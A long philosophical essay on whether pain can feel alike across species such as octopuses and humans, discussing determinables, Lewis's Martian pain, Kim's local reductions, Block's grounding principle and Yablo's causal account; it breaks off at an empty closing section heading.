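# Whether Phenomenal Character Can Be Shared Across Species

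## What sharing an experience across species would mean

An injured octopus and an injured person may both feel pain. If they do, do their experiences feel alike in some way, or are they alike only in being called "pain" and in prompting both to protect their wounds? This is a question about phenomenal character, which is what it is like for a subject to have an experience. Seeing scarlet and hearing a bell differ in phenomenal character. The phenomenal character of a toothache is how it feels, as distinct from the decay in the tooth and the wincing.

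Philosophers use the octopus as an example, but there is also empirical evidence that octopuses have feelings. Schnell, Browning and colleagues (2026), in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, assessed this evidence against eight criteria and had high or very high confidence that octopuses meet six of them. In one experiment they describe, octopuses with a crushed arm held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later, three of the five injured animals were wrapping neighbouring arms around the wound. No single criterion is conclusive, and evidence that an animal feels something does not show what the feeling is like. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, warn that similar function alone does not establish equivalent experience. So even someone who is sure that octopuses feel pain can doubt that their pain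 is anything like ours.

### Determinables and determinates

Two experiences could differ and still have a character in common, much as scarlet and navy look different but are both colours. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, in *Logic, Part I* (1921), called colour and shape "determinables" and red and circular "determinates". A determinable is a general property that a thing can have only by having some more specific form of it, and its determinates are those specific forms. The labels are relative, so red is a determinate of colour but a determinable relative to scarlet.

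The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* lists fourteen features of the relation, a few of which matter most here. A thing with a determinate must also have the determinable, so whatever is scarlet is red, and whatever is red is coloured. A coloured thing must also have some particular colour, though being coloured does not fix which. Determinates at the same level of specificity exclude one another, so no surface is both red and blue all over at the same time. Red also excludes navy, because whatever is navy is blue. A determinate is a more specific way of having its determinable, so scarlet and navy things are alike in being coloured but differ in their colour.

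This last feature separates determination from other ways of being specific. On the traditional account of genus and species, a human being is an animal that is also rational, and rationality is a second property added to the first. Nobody can name a second property, independent of colour, which added to colour would yield red. Conjunctions such as "red and square" work by addition as well. They also show that entailment alone cannot define determination. Stephen Yablo, who has argued that mental properties stand to physical ones as colours stand to their shades, stated a necessary condition in 1992: P determines Q only if

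- necessarily, whatever has P has Q, and
- possibly, something has Q and lacks P.

"Red and square" meets both clauses with respect to "red", but being square is not a way of being red. Disjunctions fail for different reasons: the alternatives in "red or round" are unrelated, and a tomato satisfies both.

Some known exceptions to these rules come from sensation and imagination, so they matter when applying the model to experience. A sauce can taste sweet and sour together, so determinates of taste do not always exclude each other. A person may imagine a speckled hen without imagining a particular number of speckles, which looks like a determinable without a determinate. The safest reading is probably that an experience always has a more specific character than "pain" or "colour experience", but that this character may not be perfectly precise.

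Johnson denied that red and blue share any component that analysis could reveal. He held that we group them as colours because of "the special kind of difference which distinguishes one colour from another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates* trace his denial to an assumption that sharing a determinable would be like sharing a part, and one can reject that assumption. The logician A. N. Prior replied in 1949 that red and blue do have something in common, since each characterises a thing in respect of its colour. On either view, human and octopus pain could share a determinable without sharing an ingredient, such as a bare ache that remains once the differences are removed. Failing to imagine such an ingredient is therefore no evidence against a shared determinable.

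### Determination dimensions

Eric Funkhouser (2006), in *The Determinable-Determinate Relation*, made the phrase "in respect of" more exact. Each determinable has determination dimensions, which are the respects in which its determinates can differ as determinates of it. For colour these are hue, saturation and brightness, which Johnson had already named. Funkhouser treats the dimensions as the axes of a space. The space corresponds to the determinable, a region to a less general property such as red, and a point to a fully specific shade. One property determines another when the two have the same dimensions, the region of the first is a proper part of the region of the second, and the first keeps every feature that the second does not allow to vary, as every kind of triangle keeps three sides.

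Two shades of red illustrate this. The scores below are made up for this example, with hue in degrees around a colour circle, and saturation and brightness on scales from 0 to 100. Let red be the region where hue is within 15 degrees of zero, saturation is at least 50 and brightness is at least 30.

| Shade | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Inside the red region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright red | 5° | 90 | 80 | Yes |
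| Dark red | 355° | 90 | 40 | Yes |
| Navy | 240° | 100 | 50 | No |

As colours, the two reds differ only by 10 degrees of hue and 40 points of brightness; their saturation is the same. Wool and steel painted the bright red differ in texture and weight but have the same colour, because their colour scores are identical. Navy lies outside the red region but has a score on all three axes, so it is a co-determinate of the two reds, meaning that all three are determinates of the same determinable, colour. A musical note has no position in the space. The model also explains why a uniform surface can't have two shades at once, since it occupies only one point, and makes sense of Johnson's remark that red differs more from yellow than from orange.

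Pain also has dimensions, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Logical Structure of Kinds*, a review of Funkhouser's 2014 book, gives intensity as an example. On Funkhouser's account, a human experience and an octopus experience are both determinates of pain only if the same dimensions apply to both and the two differ, as pains, only along those dimensions. This condition is demanding, because if octopus pain varied in a way that human pain cannot, the two would seem to fall in different spaces. Someone who thinks experiences can be shared across species could answer that pain in general has the extra dimension, and that all human pains happen to have the same value on it.

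Behaviour hints at how octopuses' pain might vary. Octopuses groom an injured spot with the beak after a crush, pinch or cut, but after an injection of dilute acid they also strip away some of the skin. Schnell and colleagues suggest that the animals may represent the type of pain as well as its location. If so, their pain varies in quality, but not necessarily along the same dimensions as human pain. Sinmez and colleagues say their framework for assessing animals does not allow direct comparisons of intensity between species. If the reason is that there is nothing to compare, and not just that we lack a way to measure it, that would count against a shared determinable, because Johnson held that qualities are comparable only when they belong to the same determinable.

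### Three levels at which sharing might hold

Two creatures could share phenomenal character at three levels of generality. The most general is consciousness as such, the property of having some phenomenal character or other, which the philosopher Ned Block calls "phenomenality". The middle level consists of kinds of experience, such as pain or colour experience. The most specific level consists of exact characters, such as this throb at exactly this strength. Creatures that share a more specific level also share the more general ones, but they can share a general level without sharing a more specific one. For example, a person and an octopus could both be in pain without having any fully specific character in common. They could also both be conscious while the octopus felt nothing of the same kind as human pain.

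Johnson's logic gives a reason for caution about treating the top level as the safest, even though it requires the least similarity. Johnson held that colour and pitch fall under no higher determinable, and that is why nobody can say whether scarlet or navy is closer to middle C. The ontologist Ingvar Johansson similarly holds that a continuous series can connect any two determinates of one determinable, but that no such series leads from a colour to a shape. If experiences of colour and pitch are separated in the same way, then consciousness as such is not a determinable of them even within one person, and something else must unite them. Pain in two species might be a better candidate for a shared determinable, since one can at least conceive of a graded series of creatures between a person and an octopus, although conceiving of these creatures would not tell us how their pains are ordered.

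### Roles and realizers

Much of the debate about minds unlike ours relies on three further notions. A mental state's functional role is its pattern of causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the causes of pain include tissue damage, and its effects include a desire for relief and behaviour such as nursing the damaged part. The realizer is the physical state that plays the role in a given creature. Multiple realization occurs when physically different states play the same role in different creatures, much as different mechanisms can all be mousetraps. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967. He argued that many kinds of animals, including octopuses, seem to feel pain, and that their brains are unlikely to all share one physical-chemical state.

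Multiple realization does not by itself show that a phenomenal character is shared. If being in pain is just having a state with the right role, then a person and an octopus with such states are both in pain, and there is no further question of whether they share it. But Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, notes that one can coherently think of mental properties as having intrinsic natures, such as a phenomenal feel, that are merely correlated with certain neural states. In that case, two creatures could have states that play the same role but feel different.

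Realizers are also not the same as determinates. Neural states differ along the dimensions that neuroscience describes, and intensity of pain is not one of them. Funkhouser concludes that the neural state behind human pain and the very different state behind an imagined Martian's pain are not two specific forms of pain. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions this. Funkhouser counts a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew as different determinates of corkscrew because their mechanisms differ, so a science of pain could likewise treat different mechanisms as different kinds of pain. This objection has force against a general claim about what science must do, but less against a claim about phenomenal character, where a difference in mechanism matters only if it changes how the pain feels.

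### Rival answers, and the example of jade

Philosophers have given three main answers to the question about the octopus. Some hold that human pain and octopus pain are determinates of one phenomenal determinable, however much they differ in detail. Others hold a species-indexed view, on which sameness of phenomenal character holds only relative to a species or physical kind. On this view, asking whether the octopus feels what a person feels is like asking whether it is noon without naming a place. Part of the background to this view is Kim's argument that the physical correlate of a mental property is fixed only relative to a type of physical structure. But Kim's thesis is about the brain, and a further premise is needed to show that how things feel is also relative. A third group thinks there may be no fact of the matter, because our words do not pick out one property precisely enough to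 settle the case. David Papineau argues this about the term for consciousness as such.

Using one word for both creatures does not decide between these answers. For centuries carvers and traders had a single word, "jade", and a single workable concept to go with it. In the nineteenth century chemists found that the word covered two minerals, jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium) and nephrite (a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron). To be jade is to be either jadeite or nephrite. Philosophers call such a property a heterogeneous disjunction when its alternatives have nothing relevant in common. "Pain" could be a word of this sort, covering human pain and octopus pain as "jade" covers the two minerals.

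Jade passes several of the tests for a determinable. All jadeite is jade, any piece of jade must be either jadeite or nephrite, and no pure specimen is both. But jadeite and nephrite do not differ in "jade-ness" as two reds differ in colour. They differ in composition and crystal structure, as any two minerals might. Some philosophers hold that every determinable, including colour, is really a disjunction of its determinates, but they too need the colours to resemble one another to distinguish colour from jade. Entailment and exclusion among our words will therefore not settle much about the octopus. The issue is whether its pain and a person's pain resemble each other as pains, along dimensions that both pains have.

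## Martian pain and pain relative to a species

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that whether a creature is in pain depends on which population we should judge it by. He based this view on two imagined cases, a madman and a Martian, both of whom he thought could be in pain. The madman has the same brain state as other people in pain, but it has the wrong causes and effects. It makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics instead of wincing. The Martian responds to injury much as we do but has a very different body. When he is injured, small cavities in his feet inflate, and their inflation plays the role that a neural state plays in us.

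Two leading theories of mind each imply that one of these sufferers is not in pain. According to the identity theory, pain is the physical state that plays the pain role in us. The stock example is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that the Martian lacks. According to functionalism, being in pain is being in any state that plays the pain role, and the madman's state does not play it.

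Lewis combined the theories. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out the definition in two steps:

- A state is pain for a population if and only if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of the pain role whenever a member of the population is in it.
- A creature is in pain if and only if it is in a state that is pain for the appropriate population.

The firing of C-fibres is therefore pain for human beings, and the inflation of foot cavities is pain for Martians. The madman is one of the few exceptions among human beings, but he is still human, so he is in pain when his C-fibres fire, whatever they make him do. The word "pain" works a little like "the president", which refers to different people at different times. Lewis (1994) later wrote in *Reduction of Mind* that human pain might be one thing and Martian pain something else.

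Lewis meant this as an account of how pain feels, not only of when to use the word. "Pain is a feeling", he wrote at the end of the 1980 paper, concluding that any theory of which states are pain is also a theory of what those states are like. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) added that critics who accuse him of leaving out phenomenal qualities are "just talking about pain and various aspects of its functional role". But if the theory is about feelings, how one creature feels can depend on facts about others. Had C-fibres played some other role in most people, the madman would not have been in pain when his fired, even if nothing inside him had been different.

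### Choosing the population

Everything now depends on which population is the appropriate one. Lewis gave four criteria:

1. The population is the human population.
2. The creature belongs to it.
3. The creature is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

Lewis did not say exactly how to weigh these criteria. Alward supposes that they count equally, so the relevant population is the one that meets the most. Alward then applies the theory to a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate as other Martians' do, but with the wrong causes and effects. The table shows which criteria each population meets.

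| Creature | Humans | Martians | Those mad in the same way | Appropriate population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | none | Martians |
| Madman | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 2, 3 | Humans |
| Mad Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 | Three-way tie |

Lewis wanted to say that the mad Martian is in pain when his cavities inflate, but counting the criteria for the appropriate population does not give that result. If the appropriate population is humans, he is never in pain, because he has no C-fibres. If it is other mad Martians, inflation still isn't pain for him, because it does not play the pain role in them.

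Unequal weights might break the tie, but Alward doubts that any set of weights will work. Suppose that humans are unusual within a larger natural group, and that C-fibres do in most of that group what they do in the madman. He belongs to both populations, and both are natural kinds, so humans score higher only if criterion 1 outweighs criterion 3. In the case of an intelligent robot, robots of its design meet criteria 2 and 3 but are not a natural kind, while humans meet 1 and 4. Alward concludes that the robots score higher only if criterion 3 outweighs criterion 1, which contradicts the result for the madman.

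This argument assumes that criteria 2 and 4 have equal weight, which Lewis need not accept. If criteria 1 to 4 have weights of 2, 5, 1 and 3, all of these cases come out as he would want. For example, the robots score 6 and the humans 5, and in the mad Martian's case the Martians score 8, the other mad Martians 6 and the humans 5. So the theory can probably handle the mad Martian. But it is still troubling that such weights matter at all. Choosing them looks like deciding how to use the word "pain", and it is hard to see how that decision could settle what the mad Martian feels when his feet swell.

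Raven (2012), in *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?*, defends the theory partly because it can explain why it is sometimes indeterminate whether something is in pain. Natural candidates would be cases where two populations are almost equally good choices for classifying a creature. Lewis allowed that there is no definite point at which our words stop applying as imagined cases get stranger. Such vagueness in a word is easier to accept than the conclusion that, because two ways of classifying the mad Martian are equally good, his feet neither definitely hurt nor definitely don't.

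### Kim's local reductions

In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim proposed that any creature with a mental property has a type of physical structure for which a law of nature links that mental property to a physical one. All creatures with that structure have the mental property when, and only when, they have the physical property. If so, science can reduce pain separately for each structure, with human pain reducing to one physical kind and Martian pain to another. Kim calls these "local" reductions. He then argues that they leave nothing of scientific interest for "pain" in general to name.

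His argument concerns what we can learn about a whole class from some of its members. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains it with a medical example. Suppose that doctors have 50,000 records of people with arthritis whom ibuprofen helped, and no contrary cases. Everyone in these records also has "arthritis or lupus". If the records confirmed that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, because the wider claim entails the narrower one. But the records contain no evidence about lupus. Philosophers say that the property of having arthritis or lupus is not "projectible", meaning that finding a feature in some of its instances gives us no reason to expect that feature in the next one. Laws of nature require projectible properties, so there are no laws about arthritis-or-lupus.

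Kim applies the same reasoning to pain:

1. Pain occurs, as a matter of natural law, exactly when the human realizer, the reptilian realizer, the Martian realizer or some other realizer occurs.
2. These realizers are so unlike one another that the property of having one or another of them is a heterogeneous disjunction, and is not projectible.
3. If two properties always occur together as a matter of natural law, then either both are projectible or neither is.
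4. So pain is not projectible, and there are no laws about pain as such.

Suppose psychologists confirm that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. According to Kim, this gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians, because the regularity in humans depends on how our brains are wired. He also argues that a particular pain has only the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Since sciences group things by their causal powers, he concludes that human and Martian pains belong in different groups.

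This leaves Kim with two options. Pain could be a disjunctive property, as jade is. Or there could be a concept of pain, with shared rules for applying the word, but no single property that the concept picks out. Kim endorses neither option, though he finds the second more satisfying in some ways. Pains would still exist on that option, unlike witches. Kim compares them to tables, which exist although there are no laws about tables as such, and he still counts human pain, canine pain and Martian pain as genuine properties.

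Lewis's later view is close to this. He granted that everyone in pain shares the property of *being in pain*, that is, of being in whichever state plays the pain role for one's kind. But he thought this property was too disjunctive to cause anything. He wrote that crediting it with effects would be like saying that meat fried in Footscray cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora.

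Block accepts much of this reasoning but denies that the realizers of a mental state are likely to be wholly unlike one another. The laws of nature limit the ways of building a thinker, and natural selection has to work within those limits. Some regularities could therefore hold across very different creatures. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how readily subjects treat a new stimulus like a familiar one, in cases as different as pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code. In all his data, this tendency falls off exponentially as the stimuli become less alike.

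Other regularities probably depend on how a particular nervous system works. In the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised aircraft sometimes felt old dental pains again as their sinuses expanded, and the pains traced back to dental work done without local anaesthetic. We shouldn't expect the same of Martians. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree, and that pain may be projectible for some purposes and not for others. This seems right, and it weakens step 2 of Kim's argument, though how much depends on how tight the natural limits are, which Block says we don't know.

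Even if Kim's argument succeeds, it may not be about how pain feels. In 1992 he acknowledged a "phenomenological conception" of pain, on which all pains have in common that they hurt. He put it aside because people who hold it would reject reduction anyway. By 2005, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, he had come to hold that feelings are an exception to reduction. He argued that a mental property is reducible only if we can define it by its causal role, and that we cannot do this for "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, because two states could play exactly the same role and still differ in quality. He added that similarities and differences among qualia do show up in behaviour and so are reducible in principle.

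This exception matters for the species-indexed view because Kim's argument from disjunction depends on pain being nothing more than its realizers taken together. If painfulness is a further quality that no functional role defines, we cannot assume that it differs wherever the realizers do. Human and Martian pain could be different physical kinds and still hurt in the same way.

### Block's demand for a ground

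If humans and Martians do feel the same pain, something should explain why two such different bodies produce the same feeling. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, argues that Lewis and Kim have no explanation. The "Canberra Plan" is the method of defining a mental state by its causal role and then looking for the physical state that plays that role. Block objects that this method picks out a physical state for each creature separately, without identifying what the creatures have in common.

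His own principle is that, if reductive physicalism is true, any phenomenal similarity must hold in virtue of a physical similarity, which is called its *ground*. A similarity is a shared property, so a physicalist who thinks that human and Martian pain feel alike must identify a physical property that both have and that explains the likeness.

Block distinguishes two claims that people call physicalism. *Ontological physicalism* is the claim that there are no souls or other immaterial things. *Metaphysical physicalism* is the claim that all pains share a physical property that makes them pains. Either could be true without the other. Humans and Martians might consist entirely of matter even though their pains share no such property. Conversely, in Block's example, our material minds might have an immaterial attachment for communicating with angels, which has nothing to do with why anything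 hurts.

Lewis was an ontological physicalist. According to his papers before 1980, human, octopus and Martian pains have only their role in common, which makes him a functionalist about ground, if he had a view of ground at all. In the 1980 theory, not even role is common to all pains, because the madman and the Martian are alike neither in role nor in physical make-up. Block finds it unclear whether Lewis thought that being the madman is like being the Martian. If it is, Lewis has nothing to ground the likeness. If it isn't, we learn less about how they feel from knowing that both are in pain than Lewis's remarks about pain and feeling suggest.

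Lewis would have pointed to supervenience, the thesis that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. In 1994 he compared the mind to a picture made of light and dark dots, whose overall pattern cannot change unless some dots change. In a case like this, he said, supervenience *is* reduction. But supervenience only rules out mental differences between physical duplicates. The Martian is not our physical duplicate, so supervenience allows his pain to feel exactly like ours or nothing like ours. Block makes the same point with examples. If one machine adds and another doesn't, they must differ physically, but it does not follow that all adding machines share a physical property that makes them adders. Wrong acts may likewise have no physical property in common that makes them wrong.

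Lewis did recognise that supervenience leaves something out. Countless features of the world supervene on physics, and most are far too complicated for anyone to notice, so the mental ones must have some hidden simplicity that lets us keep track of them. He looked for this simplicity in the causal roles that common sense assigns to mental states. Block thinks that grounding a shared feeling in a shared role would raise a new puzzle. Suppose that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch and nobody has noticed. That effect would be part of pain's full causal role, but not of the role that common sense assigns to it. It would be strange if the feeling of pain depended only on the effects that people happen to have noticed. Block admits that this does not refute the proposal, but he thinks its defenders must explain the coincidence.

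A disjunction of realizers also fails to explain why your pain feels like the Martian's, since you have one item on the list and he has another. Mentioning the population does not help either, as Block shows with a case from physics. Neutrons and antineutrons have the same causal role, because each annihilates particles of the other type and not of its own, so a definition by role alone fits both. Lewis discussed the similar case of positive and negative charge, and distinguished them by adding which is found in which part of the atoms "hereabouts". Block replies that being hereabouts cannot be part of what makes something a neutron. The same seems true of Lewis's first criterion, which favours human beings because "pain" is our word. Being one of us may help fix what the word refers to, but it cannot explain why something hurts.

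Block's principle does not show that the Martian's pain feels different from ours. Block notes Kim's 1972 point that a physical property can be quite abstract. Two very different substances can have the same temperature, so two very different nervous systems might share whatever physical property underlies pain. If they do, the principle is satisfied, and the realizers of pain are less varied than they seemed. The principle also assumes that phenomenal similarity is a substantial fact. Nobody expects a physical ground for what adding machines have in common, because adding is just a matter of what a machine does. Someone who thinks the same of pain will see no need for a physical ground there either. Lewis and Block's real disagreement is over whether pain is like adding in this respect.

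### Denying the similarity

The best reply for Lewis and Kim is to accept Block's principle but deny that it applies. If human and Martian pain are not phenomenally similar, there is no similarity to ground. Kim came close to this reply in 1992, when he granted that on his view nothing intrinsic is common to all pains, and added that functionalists must say the same. Block suspects that Lewis might have refused to compare the feelings of different individuals at all.

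In his postscript, Lewis held that someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, does not know what it is like but is not missing any information. Tasting it gives us abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it and predicting whether we would want more. If all knowledge of what experiences are like consists of such abilities, then perhaps there is no hidden fact about whether a Martian's pain feels like ours.

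A defender could mean only that the two pains feel different. But that is an ordinary comparison between species, not a species-indexed view. Experiences that differ can still share a determinable, so the defender must also deny that the two pains share even a very general phenomenal property. The most general is phenomenality. If the Martian feels anything, he seems to share this property with us, and Block can ask what grounds it. Saying that the Martian feels nothing would contradict Lewis, for whom pain is a feeling. The remaining option is to say that "there is something it is like" is itself only a shared name for unlike things, which is a much larger claim than the one about pain.

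The defender could instead adopt the species-indexed view itself, on which the question about the Martian has no answer. The difficulty is that nothing requires the indexing to stop at species. Kim concedes that a species may be too broad a category, and that the physical basis of pain may change within one organism over time. Lewis thought there might be variation even among human beings. Block traces the narrowing from pain to human pain, then to "Ned-pain" and finally to "Ned-pain-now".

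If mental states are realized differently even within a species, Kim's project is unharmed, since it would only need more and narrower reductions. He replies that neuroscientists have good reason to think that human brains do not differ hugely in how they realize mental states, but he calls this a fortunate and contingent fact. That contingency is much harder to accept for feelings. If phenomenal sameness holds only within a physical kind, then one person's toothache can feel like another's only if their brains happen to be similar enough, and a patient whose brain has reorganized after an injury could not truly say that her headaches feel the way they used to.

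## Octopus pain as a form of one general pain

The alternative to dividing pain up by species is to treat it as one property that different animals have in different ways. This idea grew out of an argument about what pain is not. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, took the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain and asked what its defenders would have to find. They would need a single state that meets three conditions:

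- The brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs are all in it whenever these animals are in pain.
- No physically possible creature that is incapable of pain could have a brain in that state.
- The laws of nature guarantee that any extraterrestrial in pain would be in it too.

Putnam, who wrote that octopuses "certainly feel pain", thought it possible that all creatures in pain share one physical state. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, yet their structures are almost identical, so evolution might also always arrive at the same physical correlate of pain. But he considered this a lot to hope for, and the theory that each psychological state is a single physical state has to hold for every other psychological state too. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different states, the theory fails. Its defenders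 could count being in *either* of those states as one physical state, but Putnam thought this too ad hoc to take seriously. It is less clear whether evolution favours his side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Shapiro argued in 2004 that, given convergent evolution, the multiple realization thesis is as likely to be false as true.

Putnam hypothesized that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He pictured an organism as a machine with a table of instructions. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement. An organism that can feel pain has sensors that normally signal damage, some capacity to learn from experience, and a ranking of outcomes that places those signals very low. It is in pain when it receives those signals. A person and an octopus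 could both fit this description, whatever their nervous systems are made of. Putnam pointed out that a body with an immaterial soul could fit it too.

He supported the hypothesis by noting that we judge whether an animal is in pain by its behaviour, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organization than of similar chemistry. But he also admitted that some of the likeness between species is "an artifact of the way in which we identify these states". We would not call an animal thirsty if its behaviour did not seem directed towards drinking. Similarly, if we say that animals are in pain only when they protect themselves from harm, then all animals "in pain" will protect themselves, and we will have learned nothing about whether their pain feels alike. The octopus argument is about what an animal must have to be in pain. In it, he assumes that "pain" names one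 property in both animals and does not try to show that this property is a feeling they share.

### A physical state that both animals could share

In 1972, Kim pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Two nervous systems that differ under one scheme of classification may be in the same physical state under another, just as water and steel can both be at 20 degrees. If the physical basis of pain is as abstract as temperature, an octopus and a person could share it. Putnam himself used temperature as an example of a successful scientific identification, so he could hardly object that such a property isn't physical.

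The temperature example can also be read as support for local reductions, on which pain in humans and pain in octopuses are separate properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Enc that temperature is several properties. Temperature in a gas is different from temperature in a solid or a plasma, and a vacuum can have a temperature although it contains no molecules. On this reading, pain differs between humans and octopuses as temperature differs between gases and solids.

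Physics gives some reason to prefer Kim's reading. Statistical mechanics defines temperature by how a system's entropy changes as it gains energy. This definition covers gases, solids and radiation, and it explains why heat flows from the hotter of two bodies to the colder whatever they are made of. Temperature is therefore a single quantity even though the mechanisms differ. Pain may not be like this. For the analogy to hold, neuroscientists would have to find a property that unifies different cases of pain as this definition unifies different cases of temperature. Kim claims only that differences in cells and chemistry do not rule out such a property.

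Hill made a related suggestion in 1991. The neural states of different brains could be specific forms (determinates) of a single general physical property (a determinable). Pain could then be identical to that general property, much as water and steel can share the property of being at 20 degrees. This would save the identity theory from Putnam's objection.

### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo's 1992 proposal also uses determinables, but he treats the mental property as the general one. He wanted to explain how a mental state can cause anything. If the firing of certain neurons is enough to make someone wince, the pain seems irrelevant to the wince. This worry rests on the exclusion principle: if something is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct from it is relevant to that effect.

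Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, reconstructs Yablo's counterexample to the exclusion principle. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by the exclusion principle its redness was irrelevant. This is absurd, since red is what Sophie learned to peck at. Yablo concludes that a determinable and its determinates do not compete as causes. Being scarlet is a specific way of being red, and if a person's neural state is likewise a specific way of being in pain, the pain and the neural state do not compete either.

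In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* (2001), Yablo argued that pain may even be a better candidate for the cause than the neural state, because a cause should be "proportional" to its effect. A proportional cause is enough for the effect and includes nothing the effect does not need. If you would still have winced had your pain occurred through a slightly different neural state, then the wince did not require the details of your actual neural state, just as the peck did not require the triangle's exact shade.

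On this proposal, people and octopuses have different neural states, each of which is a way of being in pain. The word "pain" applies to both animals in the same sense, without reference to a population. Lewis thought their common property was too disjunctive to cause anything. But if Yablo is right, pain is to its neural forms as red is to scarlet and crimson, and it can cause behavior and explain why both animals guard their wounds.

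But the proposal assumes that the two neural states are forms of one property. Yablo supports this assumption with two widely held theses. Supervenience implies that a creature in the right physical state must have the mental property, and multiple realization implies that a creature can have the mental property without being in that physical state. Together they imply that the physical state necessitates the mental property but not the reverse, just as being scarlet necessitates being red. This one-way necessitation is not enough for determination. Being red and square necessitates being red, and being jadeite necessitates being jade, but neither is a case of determination. The pattern therefore fits both the view that pain is a shared determinable and the species-indexed view that it is a heterogeneous disjunction.

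### Brain states and feelings as forms of pain

"Pain is a determinable" can mean two things that are easily confused. On Yablo's reading, the *brain-state claim*, the determinates of pain (the specific ways of being in pain) are brain states. On the other reading, the *feeling claim*, they are more specific feelings, such as a mild sting or an intense throb.

Either claim could be true without the other. A dualist, who thinks that feelings are not physical, can hold that stings and throbs are two ways of hurting while denying that any brain state is a way of hurting. Conversely, if pain had only one exact feeling, the same in every creature on every occasion, there would be no specific kinds of pain for the feeling claim to be about. Many different brain states might still be ways of having that feeling.

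The question about the octopus mainly concerns the feeling claim. If a person's throb and an octopus's very different sensation are both ways of hurting, then the two animals share a phenomenal property. The brain-state claim offers one explanation of how such different bodies could both have that property. The animals could still share it even if that explanation is wrong.

### Respects in which pains can differ

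The main objection to the brain-state claim is that brain states differ in the wrong respects. On Funkhouser's account, a determinate must have the same determination dimensions as its determinable and a narrower range of values along them. Aoyama's *Determination in Yablo* illustrates this with triangles. The dimensions of triangularity are the three side lengths, and the possible triangles are all the triples of lengths (*a*, *b*, *c*) in which each length is less than the sum of the other two. Equilateral triangles have a narrower range, the triples in which *a* = *b* = *c*. But a wooden triangle and a steel triangle that both have sides of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres do not differ in any of these dimensions, so being made of steel is not a specific way of being triangular.

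The cells and chemicals behind a pain seem more like the wood or steel a shape is made of than like its side lengths. Imagine a person and a Martian whose pains are equally intense and have exactly the same burning quality, although the Martian's nerves contain none of our chemicals. Their pains are the same as pains. But if the two neural states were determinates of pain, they would have to differ as pains, just as scarlet and crimson differ as colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ehring and Walter making this point against Yablo. Ehring adds that a precise state of searing pain might leave nothing more to specify about the pain but plenty to specify about the neurons.

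The pains in this example feel exactly the same, but octopus pain may well feel different from ours. If it does, some neural differences between the species could correspond to differences in how their pains feel. It is hard to believe that all of them would, since some differences in the chemistry of two nervous systems presumably do not affect any feeling. A full description of an octopus's neural state would therefore still include much that is not a respect in which pains can differ as pains.

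Other objections rely on different features of determination. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over at once, but a person could perhaps have two neural states at once, each sufficient for the same mental state. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) makes this objection and adds that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. A brain state that was sufficient for both a pain and a memory would break that rule.

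Harbecke replies that these objections do not apply to Yablo's theory, because they concern the traditional relation of determination between concepts, while Yablo was describing a relation in the world. If some exact microphysical property of a cup of tea guarantees that the tea is at 95 degrees, Yablo counts this as determination, although nobody could discover it by analysing the concept of temperature. On Harbecke's reading, the theory is mainly about particular events. Mary's speeding home determines her driving home because everything essential to the drive is essential to the speeding, and the speeding also has its speed essentially. The drive was fast, but it could have been slow. In the same way, your pain on a given occasion could have occurred through a different neural state, while the neural event could not.

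This may rescue Yablo's account of causation, since it explains how a pain and a neural event can be so closely related that they do not compete as causes. It helps less in explaining how two species could share phenomenal character, because your pain and an octopus's pain are separate events, however closely each is tied to the neural event in its own animal. To say what the two pains have in common, we have to appeal to properties again, and the objection about dimensions still applies to them.

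Aoyama tries to answer the objection by assuming, as he takes Yablo to do, that pain has a physical dimension. If three neural properties P₁, P₂ and P₃ can each realize pain, then pain ranges over {P₁, P₂, P₃} and P₁ covers only {P₁}. The smaller set is a proper subset of the larger, as Funkhouser requires. Aoyama notes that the assumption is controversial. It also makes the requirement for determination very easy to meet, because jade ranges over {jadeite, nephrite} in the same way. A bare list of realizers lacks the order that lets us place one triangle between two others by their side lengths, so we cannot use it to tell whether octopus pain and human pain resemble each other.

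### Wilson's reply from matching colours

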